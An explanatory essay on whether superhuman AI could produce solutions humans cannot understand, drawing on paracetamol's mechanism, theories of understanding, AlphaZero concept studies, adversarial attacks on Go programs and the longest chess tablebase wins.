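# Whether superhuman intelligence can produce solutions that humans cannot understand even in principle

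## What would it mean for a solution to be beyond human understanding?

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every domain. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists disagree about whether it could produce a solution that no human could understand, even in principle. A solution here is anything that meets a stated goal, such as a winning chess move, a proof, a working design or a plan. Some philosophers hold that human minds are by nature unable to form the concepts that certain truths require, a condition they call cognitive closure. Others hold that humans can come to understand anything that has an explanation. Both sides need to define understanding and specify which human limits they set aside when they say "in principle".

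People already use solutions that they can check but cannot explain. Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is one of the most widely used drugs in the world, and *Paracetamol* (Nicolas, Leoni and colleagues, 2026) treats its effect on fever and acute pain as established. Doctors can check this effect without knowing how the drug works, by giving it to one group of patients and a placebo to another and comparing the results. Pharmacologists long believed that it acts mainly by blocking the production of prostaglandins, but more recent reviews point to several other pathways in the central nervous system, and *Paracetamol and NSAIDs in Cancer Pain Management* describes the mechanism as not fully understood. In *Why Paracetamol Works*, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem (2025) announced that the mystery was solved. It reported that the body makes a substance from the drug that shuts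 sodium channels in pain-sensing nerves, so the pain signal never reaches the brain. This may turn out to be a large part of the answer, but fifteen months later Nicolas and colleagues were still writing of scientific uncertainty and changing accounts of the mechanism.

Not knowing how paracetamol works has practical consequences. For decades doctors recommended it for osteoarthritis and low back pain, where later trials found little or no benefit. A good account of the mechanism might have warned them. Without one, they had to learn where the drug works from separate trials for each condition.

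*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) also cites general anaesthesia, which doctors used for more than a century without a complete account of its mechanism, and lithium, which they still use without one. Heidari and Mohseni propose that science keep separate records of "verified" findings, which a research community has checked by methods it accepts, and "understood" findings, which its members can also explain, defend and contest.

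### Six things a person may fail to do

Someone who says they don't understand a solution may be unable to predict it, recognise it as a solution, check it, follow each of its steps, grasp why it works, or find it without help. Only failing to grasp why it works is a failure of understanding in the strict sense. Each of these six problems can occur without most of the others.

Foreseeing a result is the easiest ability to distinguish from understanding it. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) quotes a remark that the computing pioneer Alan Turing made some seventy years earlier, that machines often took him by surprise, largely because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect. Turing was able to understand everything about the machines, even when he failed to predict what they would do.

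Failing to recognise a solution is stranger, and paracetamol is again an example. The American chemist Harmon Northrop Morse first made it in 1878 and understood every step of the synthesis. Early clinical researchers then wrongly concluded that it harmed the blood, and doctors favoured two related drugs, acetanilide and phenacetin. Researchers did not show until the late 1940s that the body turns both of those drugs into paracetamol, which accounts for much of their effect. By then chemists had known how to make the better drug for some seventy years, and for much of that time patients taking the other two had unknowingly produced it in their own bodies.

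Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people can say offhand which two whole numbers, both larger than 1, multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can check in a minute that 83 and 97 do. It is also possible to understand a solution without being able to check it. A general may fully understand why a feint should draw the enemy north, but have no way to establish beforehand that it will.

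Following the steps of a solution is different from understanding why it works. Heidari and Mohseni point out that mathematicians can verify every line of a proof, and so be sure of the theorem, yet still not see the reason for it. Machine-made proofs have sharpened this worry. But a person can also understand why a result holds and be unable to follow the steps. Anyone who knows long multiplication knows why a computer's product of two 1,000-digit numbers comes out as it does, but the school method takes a million single-digit multiplications, more than anyone would work through by hand.

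### A test for understanding

Understanding why a solution works seems to take more than knowing the cause. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, asks what someone gains in moving from knowing that a cup of coffee spilled to understanding why it spilled. A prominent answer, at least as old as Aristotle, is knowledge of the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports a challenge to this answer from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which someone learns from a reliable source that the moon's pull causes the tides. This person knows the cause, but we would still expect them to ask how the pull produces the tides. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, argues more generally that having a correct explanation is not enough, because one must also grasp it. On his account, grasping a property that figures in an explanation means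 being able to recognise instances of it.

Several philosophers have tried to define this grasp, mostly in terms of what a person can do. Alison Hills speaks of "cognitive control". A person can accept on someone's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, yet barely see how the two claims connect. To understand, they must be able to work with that connection and draw inferences from it. Catherine Elgin stresses the ability to handle new cases. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen before. Grimm adds that a person must be able to anticipate how a change in one part of a structure will, or will not, change the others.

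In Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks's account, as Krenn and colleagues describe it, scientists can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. Krenn and colleagues chose this account because an outsider can apply it by looking at what scientists can do. They imagine a computer that discovers the best material yet for storing energy. Batteries would improve enormously, but chemists would have gained no understanding unless they could use the underlying principles elsewhere without running the computation again.

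*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow for ethics because it leaves out the role of first-hand experience. The objection has less force for a proof or an engine, where these accounts of understanding agree well enough to yield a practical test. A tester gives a person the solution and any accompanying explanation, then changes the problem. A person who understands the solution can say in their own words why it worked, adapt it to the new problem, and say where it would stop working, all without repeating the full calculation.

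The number 8,051 shows the test at work. It is 90² − 7², and a difference of two squares always splits into a product:

90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

Someone who sees that 8,051 is 90² − 7², and therefore 83 × 97, can use the same method to factor 9,991, which is 100² − 3² and therefore 97 × 103. They can also explain that searching for such squares is slow when the two factors are far apart. Someone who has only multiplied 83 by 97 to check the answer can do neither, though both people are equally sure the answer is correct.

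The test rightly measures performance rather than the feeling of having understood, which can be mistaken. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when their explanations are badly wrong. Two cautions apply to the results. Understanding comes in degrees, so a person may pass with a small change to the problem and fail with a large one. De Regt and Dieks also tie intelligibility to context, including scientists' skills, so a whole generation may fail the test on a theory that their grandchildren learn at university.

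### Two ways of being incomprehensible

If nobody ever passes the test for some solution, however long they try, it could be for either of two very different reasons.

One possibility is that no explanation exists for anyone. For example, there are about 10⁴⁶ possible round trips through forty towns, and there may be no reason why one is the shortest except that all the others are longer. A brute fact is a truth with no explanation much shorter than the exhaustive calculation that establishes it. The best-known place to look for such facts is in endgame tablebases, which give the exact result and best moves for every chess position with a few given pieces. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (2024)* mentions the philosopher Wilkenfeld's theory, which treats understanding as the compression of information. If that theory is right, there is nothing to understand in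 a calculation that cannot be compressed. A far greater mind could do the calculation faster and remember every line of it, but it could not explain the result any better than we can.

The other possibility is that an explanation exists but human minds cannot grasp it. It might be too long, have too many interdependent parts to consider at once, or need concepts that no human brain can form, as believers in cognitive closure suppose. A superintelligence could then pass the test that every human fails, because it would know how to vary the solution and when to distrust it.

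An answer that checks out but that nobody can explain may have no explanation, or it may have one that humans cannot understand. A person holding the answer has the same evidence in both cases. They would also have the same evidence if an ordinary explanation existed and nobody had found it yet, which is probably the case with paracetamol. So the fact that an answer baffles everyone shows very little about the limits of human minds. If a chess win has no explanation at all, it is not evidence that the machine that found it has thoughts people cannot have. The rest of the dispute depends on this distinction between explanations that do not exist and explanations that are beyond human reach.

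### What "in principle" sets aside

A solution is incomprehensible in principle if humans could not understand it even with certain limits removed. Whether superhuman intelligence can produce such solutions depends greatly on which limits those are.

"Beyond human understanding" may mean that one person, working without help, could not understand the solution in a lifetime. This definition assumes that the person has enough schooling, money and interest, but still has a human lifespan and memory. A great deal is beyond understanding in this sense, and that has no very deep implications.

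The word "human" may instead refer to humanity with writing, computers and unlimited time. Lifespan is then no longer a limit, and paper and machines make up for poor memory, but each brain stays as it is. Heidari and Mohseni argue that a group can understand something that no single member grasps whole, because the members hold different parts and depend on one another. Following earlier work, they also warn that a group's understanding is empty if no member needs to grasp anything. They therefore require that the grasp be spread over human members who can, as a community, check and contest the result. Without some such condition, an explanation that sat unread on a disk would count as human understanding. Even this condition may not be enough when the whole point of an explanation is how ten thousand parts act together, because ten thousand specialists who each understood one part might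 still not understand how the parts interact.

The most generous reading of "human understanding" includes humans with enhanced minds. Krenn and colleagues suggest an interface, which they call futuristic, that would send computed data to the brain without passing through the senses. That alone would increase the information reaching the brain more than the ability to understand it. If memory, attention and the ability to form concepts could all grow without limit, "beyond humans in principle" would come close to meaning "beyond any mind", and only brute facts, which have no explanation, would qualify. One might then wonder whether such beings were still human in any sense that mattered to the question.

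Brute facts remain unexplained on all of these readings. A community may be able to understand an explanation that is too long for one person. But if an explanation needs concepts that no present brain can form, people could not understand it until someone changed the brain.

How long is too long for one person? Reading speed gives a rough ceiling. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute on average, with most people between 175 and 300. Take 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, every day for 50 years:

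250 × 60 × 8 × 365 × 50 ≈ 2.2 billion words.

The slow end of Brysbaert's range gives about 1.5 billion words, and the fast end about 2.6 billion. Speed-reading does not help much. Brysbaert cites earlier work which found that people cannot read faster than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding, and even reading at that rate for all 50 years would bring the total to only about 8.8 billion.

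The true limit must be far lower. These speeds are for ordinary prose, and a page of dense mathematics can take an hour. Also, no one remembers two billion words well enough to connect the last with the first. A thousand readers could together read 2.2 trillion words, but each would have read only a thousandth of the explanation, which raises the earlier doubt about the specialists again.

The ceiling applies to the explanation, however, and the record of a calculation can be far longer than its explanation. Multiplying two million-digit numbers by the school method takes a trillion single-digit multiplications, more than anyone could read in a hundred lifetimes, but a child's textbook explains the method in a few pages. Whether a solution is too long to understand depends on the length of the shortest explanation that would let a person pass the test, which can't be determined from the length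 of the machine's working alone.

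## Why can people follow superhuman chess and Go?

Chess and Go programs have been far stronger than any human for years, so professionals have had time to study how they play. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* measures the gap in Elo ratings, which predict how two players will score against each other from the difference in their ratings. No human Go player has rated above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, reached 5,185. On the standard Elo formula, someone 1,285 points weaker would score about one point in 1,600 games. This figure is rough because programs this strong get their ratings by playing other programs. Professionals still routinely use such programs as tutors, which suggests that they can understand at least some of the moves.

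### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero, which DeepMind built after AlphaGo Zero, learns a game by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe its two parts, a neural network and a search. Given a position, the network computes

p, v = f(z),

where z encodes the position and the moves before it, p gives a probability for each possible next move, and v is the expected result of the game.

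The search looks ahead by starting with the moves that the network rates most probable, following each to the resulting position, and running the network again there. It uses the new value to correct its estimates of the moves that led to that position. Moves with good estimates get more of the remaining search, and AlphaZero normally plays the one that the search has tried most often. During training, AlphaZero plays itself repeatedly, and after each batch of games the training procedure adjusts the network to predict the results and the moves that the search tried most often.

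AlphaZero's search covers very little of the game. McGrath and colleagues assume about 25 possible moves a turn, which gives a quarter of a billion lines of play after three moves by each side. After ten moves by each side there are about 10²⁸ lines, more than any computer will search. AlphaZero therefore depends on its network to select the few lines worth examining and to evaluate the positions where those lines end.

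### Move 37

The best-known superhuman move came from an earlier program, AlphaGo, in its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, a former Go world champion. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth. Go teachers had long advised against this because it lets the opponent take secure territory along the side. Some commentators at first thought it was a mistake. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing the move. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* notes that people have described the program's strategy as "alien".

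Professionals later explained the move with ideas they already had. Black gave up some territory at the side in return for influence over the centre, where the new stone worked together with black stones elsewhere on the board. Every Go player knows that trade. The surprise was that it was worth making so early and so far from the edge, where teachers had thought it gave up too much territory. This explanation makes the move look reasonable, but nobody could use it to work out that the move was better than the alternatives.

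Ke Jie, then the world number one, lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017 and said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". The version that beat him did not play perfectly either. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, which quotes his remark, reports that AlphaGo Zero defeated that version 89–11 a few months later.

### The argument from regularities

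People could explain move 37, perhaps because a superhuman player with limited search must rely on regularities that hold across many positions, and people should be able to learn these. A program that cannot search every line of play must constantly judge positions it has never seen, and it can judge them well only if they share something with positions from its training. In chess, for example, an exposed king tends to be a weakness wherever the other pieces stand. Teachers pass on such regularities to students by stating them or by showing examples. The argument does not apply to endgame tablebases, which rest on a complete calculation and need no regularities.

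Most of this argument is hard to dispute. The last step is doubtful because it assumes that if a regularity exists, a human can learn it.

### Human concepts in a self-taught machine

McGrath and colleagues tested whether chess players would recognise AlphaZero's regularities. They took positions from 100,000 recorded human games and scored each position for many known concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops and how safe the king is. Many of the scores came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had coded such concepts by hand. For each concept and each layer of AlphaZero's network, they looked for a weighted sum of the layer's activity that would predict the score. They checked the predictions on fresh positions and compared them with predictions from the raw board and from an untrained network.

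Many human concepts could be recovered this way, with high but imperfect accuracy. When McGrath and colleagues fitted AlphaZero's evaluations to the number of each type of piece on each side, they got relative piece values close to those in beginners' books. Material mattered first in training, and king safety and mobility gained weight later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, saw a similar order when he compared games between successive versions of the program, before seeing the other results. The earliest version misjudged material, and later ones differed mainly in how well they judged attacks on the king.

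This is good evidence that a mind with no human teacher can arrive at human ideas, but weaker evidence that those ideas explain superhuman play, because a successful prediction shows that the information is present in the network, not that the network uses it to choose moves. For most concepts, the predictions stopped improving about halfway through the network's 20 layers, and McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers. Stockfish's measure of threats became harder to recover as AlphaZero grew stronger. The knowledge that people can recognise in AlphaZero may be mostly elementary.

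Some of AlphaZero's preferences may have no reason behind them. In one common opening, many experts regard two replies for Black as equally good. One training run gave 92.8% of its probability to one reply, and another run gave 89.2% to the other. There is probably no explanation for why each run favoured the reply it did.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players did not have and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of the results.

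They represented a concept as a vector, a list of weights on the activity in one layer of the network. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in some position with inferior lines that its search had also considered. If a concept lay behind the choice, it should be more strongly present along the chosen line. So they solved the problem

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

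where v is the concept vector, z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of an inferior one. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality runs the other way. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, and keeping it small sets most of them to zero, so that the concept stays simple. The problem is convex, which means that a computer cannot get stuck at a solution that only looks best locally. To get advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues used only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

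Many of the resulting vectors were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They compared its improvement with that of the same network trained on random positions. To test for novelty, they collected 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and recorded the network's activity on each set. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the activity on AlphaZero's games than from the activity on human games.

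Four players then took part: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, four puzzles to a concept. They next studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report the scores without saying whose they are:

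| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, to provoke a black pawn into attacking it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter of Black's king, which justifies the apparent loss of time. In one line, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move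 "clever" and explained the reasons for it. This player's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four on new puzzles from the same concept.

The player partly passes the test for understanding, because they could say why the move worked and could sometimes apply the idea to a new position. The plan also has a specific condition for failure, which anyone with an engine can check. The sacrifice doesn't work without the pawn's advance.

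The study was small, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, and had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from learning to expect strange moves in general. But the scoring may also have missed some learning, since players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

### Better Go after AlphaGo

Go professionals have had longer to learn from superhuman programs. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals, drawn from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after KataGo's own choice. They rated a move higher the less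 it lowered the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's choice.

The quality of play changed relatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues found that, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game, a new move was on average about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves before the programs' release. After the release, the difference was about 0.1 percentage points.

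Shin and colleagues tested whether players had only memorised the programs' moves. They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves still showed the improvement. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had diverged from every earlier game by move 21, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred moves. So players had learned something that carried over to new positions, as the argument from regularities predicts.

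A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes of improvement, so it helps to compare players with and without access to the new programs. *Computers and chess masters* reports that players with access improved, while Go players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access, did not improve significantly. It also reports that the improvement levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and that younger players gained considerably more than older ones. These results do not show how well the players could explain their better moves. Some may have picked up a feel for good shapes that they could not put into words.

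### How much can people learn?

The evidence shows that some superhuman knowledge is teachable, but not how much. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, so the grandmasters never saw the rest. The step that chose the student networks removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. That figure doesn't measure the share of AlphaZero's ideas that people cannot learn, because the selection depended on how networks performed and no human had tried to learn the discarded concepts. The method also looked only for concepts that a weighted sum can capture, and AlphaZero may have others.

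A regularity can also be too large to state. Judging by its design, AlphaZero's network has more than 20 million adjustable numbers. If each took as long to read as ten words, a person reading eight hours a day could finish them in under five years. They would learn almost nothing about chess, because although the numbers determine exactly how the network judges every position, a reader couldn't work out from them what to look for on the board. A useful explanation has to pick out a few features that matter, but some of AlphaZero's judgements may depend on thousands of considerations that each count a little. Even after Schut and colleagues had found a concept and taught it, they had trouble describing it in words without oversimplifying.

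Explaining a move afterwards is also easier than finding it. One grandmaster in the study called an idea "very nice" but "hard to spot", and even after training the four players missed more than half of the puzzles. A player who misses a move may still understand it when shown. But a commentator can give a plausible explanation for almost any strong move once the result is known. To show understanding, the explanation must also help with the next position or identify a change that would make the move bad. The explanation of the bishop move does this, but the usual explanation of move 37 does so only vaguely.

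The parts of AlphaZero's play that people have not learned do not necessarily involve ideas they cannot understand. AlphaZero can examine far more positions than a person can, and some of its moves are good for reasons that only calculation reveals. Schut and colleagues point out that people cannot acquire this capacity, though they may still learn ideas that a machine found by using it. A player who understood every pattern AlphaZero's network had learned would still lose to it because the player would calculate less. The gap in Elo ratings is therefore a poor measure of how much of the machine's play is beyond human understanding.

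### When people see what the machine misses

People understand one type of Go position better than the superhuman program KataGo does. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that was trained only to beat KataGo and learned to set a trap. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker builds a small group and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside, and KataGo fails to save it in time.

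One of the paper's authors, a strong Go player, learned the method and used it without a computer's help to beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at settings where top professionals normally lose. They also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server, and beat it in a game where it began with nine extra stones. A machine found a winning plan against a superhuman player, and a human understood the plan well enough to carry it out, as we would expect from the argument from regularities. But the trap works because KataGo had learned a rule for judging groups that fails on rings, and amateurs can easily see the danger.

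Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to fix this weakness and only partly succeeded. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the trap to its training, and the improved program defended well against the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker, which made a larger ring and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very deeply. They also trained a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on that copy, beat it in 81% of games at a moderate search setting, though deeper search made the copy harder to beat. Replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer did not remove the weakness.

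To a human, these new traps differ only slightly from the old one and are no harder to escape. A person who understands that a surrounded group needs a way out can apply that rule to a ring of any shape or size. For these traps, the human rule is both simpler and more accurate than what KataGo learned. KataGo learned in training to defend against the rings it had met, but those defences did not work reliably against new variations.

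Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It can recover only by taking one stone back, but the rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier position. Giving up the stones would not have helped KataGo even if the rules had allowed the recapture. The move was a blunder, but a spectator who knew only the program's rating might have spent hours looking for a deep idea behind it.

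## Why can nobody explain the longest chess endgames?

A program with an endgame tablebase looks up the position and plays the best move listed there, so it does not need the regularities that make some of AlphaZero's play teachable. From some positions, best play lasts hundreds of moves, and even grandmasters cannot say what most of those moves are for. These endings are the best-known candidates for brute facts.

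### Solving a game from the end

Programmers build tablebases by retrograde analysis, which means working backwards from final positions. The same method solves a game in which two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever cannot move loses.

A player facing an empty pile has lost, so we mark 0 as a loss. With 1, 2 or 3 counters left, the player to move can empty the pile, so those numbers are wins. With 4 left, every move gives the opponent 1, 2 or 3, so 4 is a loss. With 5, 6 or 7 left, the player can reduce the pile to 4, so those are wins. In general, a position is a win if at least one move leads to a position already marked as a loss, and a loss if every move leads to a position already marked as a win.

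| Counters left | Player to move | Turns until the game ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | loses | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | wins | 1 |
| 4 | loses | 2 |
| 5, 6, 7 | wins | 3 |
| 8 | loses | 4 |
| 9, 10, 11 | wins | 5 |
| 12 | loses | 6 |

The losing positions are the multiples of four, so you win by leaving your opponent a multiple of four. This works because you can answer one counter with three, two with two and three with one, so each round removes four counters until your opponent faces an empty pile.

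A table for a million counters would have a million rows, and this one rule replaces them all. Someone who knows why the rule works can also change it to fit a new game. If players may take up to four counters instead of three, a player facing four can take them all, so a player wins by leaving multiples of five. If the limit stays at three but whoever takes the last counter loses, a player wins by leaving one more than a multiple of four.

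### Working backwards from checkmate

To build a chess table, a programmer lists every legal arrangement of the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. Suppose White has a king and a rook against a lone king. ChessBase's *Perfect endgame play* describes the marking, which goes as follows:

1. Mark every position in which Black is in checkmate.
2. Mark every position in which White has a move that leads to one of these. White mates in one.
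3. Mark every position in which all of Black's legal moves lead to positions from step 2.
4. Mark every remaining position in which White can move to one from step 3. White mates in two.
5. Continue in the same way until a round adds no new positions.

With king and rook against king, the process stops at mate in 16. White cannot force mate from any position that is still unmarked. Using the finished table, White always chooses the move that leads to the fastest mate, and Black chooses the move that delays it longest. Captures and promotions lead to endings with different pieces, so programmers have to complete the tables for those endings first.

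The programmer never has to tell the computer that an exposed king is weak or that a knight is poorly placed in a corner. In *Chess Endgame News*, Haworth even defines the endgame as the positions that data and algorithms can settle "without chessic insight".

The tables are enormous. *Op1*, from the free chess site Lichess, gives about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ legal positions with seven pieces, counting kings and pawns, and 3.8 × 10¹⁶ with eight. Looking at one position a second without a break would take 13 million years for the seven-piece set and 1.2 billion for the eight-piece set. The first public seven-piece tables, which a team at Moscow State University completed in 2012, took up about 140 terabytes, according to ChessBase (2022). Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* reports that two machines later took five months to generate the whole set in a more compact format, Syzygy, which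 needs 18.4 terabytes.

Nobody has computed all the eight-piece tables. The physicist Marc Bourzutschky has published part of the set with Lichess. It covers positions in which a white and a black pawn block each other's path to promotion. These are only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but they include about half of those that arise in actual games, and they fill about 69 terabytes. *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* (Silver, 2022) puts the full set at more than 700 terabytes. A programmer in *Tablebase suggestion*, a forum discussion from February 2026, puts it at one or two petabytes.

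### Wins of more than 500 moves

Chess programmers measure the length of a win in two ways. "Moves to mate" counts every move up to checkmate. "Moves to conversion" stops earlier if White can capture a piece or promote a pawn and still be winning. *Chess Endgame Records* (Haworth, 2013) lists the longest wins by both measures for up to seven pieces. The eight-piece figure comes from Bourzutschky.

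| Pieces | Longest win, in moves to mate | Longest known win, in moves to conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | 19 |
| 4 | 43 | 33 |
| 5 | 127 | 114 |
| 6 | 262 | 243 |
| 7 | 549 | 517 |
| 8 | unknown | 584 |

Both six-piece records come from the same position, with a rook and a knight against two knights. Lewis Stiller found the 243-move conversion in 1991. In his line White captures a knight on move 243 and gives mate on move 246, so people expected the fastest forced mate to take no more than 246 moves. Ken Thompson and Peter Karrer found in 2000 that it takes 262. Mate can take longer because a defender who wants only to delay the first capture may allow a quick mate afterwards. The two lines are identical until Black's 205th move.

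A move that is perfect by one measure can therefore be wasteful by the other. On move 243 of his line, White could have mated one move sooner by giving check instead of capturing the knight. Some moves in these lines may look strange because of the measure the programmer chose rather than because of anything deep in the position.

In 2006, Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found the 517-move win, in which a queen and a knight beat a rook, a bishop and a knight. The Moscow team later found the 549-move mate, in which White starts with a queen and a pawn against the same three pieces. The pawn promotes to a knight after six moves, which gives the same material as in the 517-move win. Bourzutschky prefers to count moves to conversion because such preliminary moves can lengthen a mate without making it more complex.

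He announced the 584-move win in 2022. White has a rook, two bishops and a pawn against a queen and a pawn, and both bishops stand on dark squares, so one of them must have started as a pawn. *How is work on 8-man tablebases progressing?*, a forum discussion from 2024, reproduces his note on the position, in which he reports that two independent programs confirmed the result. Confirmation matters because a programming error could also produce hundreds of moves that nobody can explain. Haworth reports that the people who checked Konoval's earlier tables used code entirely separate from the code that generated them.

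The eight-piece record is shorter than many people had predicted. Haworth noticed that the longest mate grew about tenfold for every three pieces added, and from this trend he calculated a 97% chance that some eight-piece mate would take at least 905 moves. A longer win may yet turn up in the tables that nobody has computed. But Bourzutschky suspects that the board is becoming so crowded that captures cut the long wins short. He may be right even though nobody can explain the individual moves, since people can sometimes explain a general fact about millions of games without understanding any one of them.

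### Krabbé's five positions

Tim Krabbé, a Dutch novelist and chess writer, played through the 262-move mate in 2000 and called it an eerie experience, "like being revealed the Meaning of Life, but it's in Estonian". He wrote that a grandmaster understands these moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday.

In 2014 Krabbé asked whether anyone could put the positions after Black's 100th, 200th, 300th, 400th and 500th moves of the 549-move win in the right order. If White is making steady progress towards mate, the later positions should look better for White. Krabbé could see no difference. If anything, Black's pieces seemed freer after 400 moves than after 200. White's king visits all but 12 of the 64 squares, and Black's king wanders between the corners, the edges and the centre with no apparent pattern. The decisive position, in which Black cannot avoid losing a rook for a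 minor piece, arises suddenly after move 508, with Black's king near the middle of the board.

Haworth had been more hopeful. He wrote that people could perhaps analyse such lines and explain them by some principles of chess, to which Krabbé replied, "Very perhaps, I'm afraid." Krabbé counted at least a thousand moves that he could never understand, out of 1,097 by the two sides. Haworth wrote more cautiously in the August 2014 edition of his records, where he called the extreme positions "the greatest challenge to explain in chess terms".

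Krabbé's test is a good one because a person could put the five positions in order only with some grasp of White's plan. The result is weaker evidence than he implies, because he was reporting one strong amateur's impression and did not compare how grandmasters and beginners did on the test. Still, no one has published an explanation of the win that would let a reader order the positions.

People can also sometimes describe the outline of a long win without being able to explain it. Silver gives an eight-piece example in which White needs 273 moves to reach a clearly winning position. White's king goes round behind the pawns to the other end of the board, then returns by much the same route. Finally, White traps Black's king with threats of mate and wins a bishop. This summary is easy to follow, but it does not show why the king had to make the first journey. A player with only the summary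 would not know what to do if one pawn stood a square further back.

These records are extreme cases. *Tablebase suggestion* reproduces Bourzutschky's figures for one eight-piece ending, where White has a queen, a rook, a bishop and a knight against two queens. In about 84% of the positions where White is to move and can win, the win takes a single move, nearly always a capture. *Eight-piece tablebases*, by Rocky64, shows an eight-piece position in which whoever has to move loses, and the winning play is short enough for people to follow.

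### Attempts to find the rules

People have extracted rules from some of the smaller tables, with mixed results. The best-known attempt involved the ending of two bishops against a knight. For more than a century, theorists had believed the knight could draw by keeping to a defensive set-up that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published in 1851. Thompson's table showed in 1983 that the bishops generally win, although it can take 66 moves to capture the knight. John Roycroft, a British authority on endgames, then worked with the artificial intelligence researchers Donald Michie and Ivan Bratko to see whether an expert could learn the ending from the table. Roycroft studied the table's lines and played the bishops against its best defence. He made progress but did not master the ending.

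At the 1992 Linares tournament, grandmaster Jan Timman adjourned a game against Jonathan Speelman in a position that could lead to the same ending, two bishops against a knight. *A Database as a Second* reports that Timman prepared from published computer analysis of that ending and won. He only needed to know enough to beat another human, which is much less than Roycroft was attempting.

The British grandmaster John Nunn used the tables to explain rook endings, endings without pawns, and endings with bishops and knights in three books published between 1992 and 1995. Haworth writes that Nunn has done as much as anyone to translate the raw data into "higher-level information". The books cover endings with at most five pieces, where the longest wins are far shorter than the ones Krabbé could not understand.

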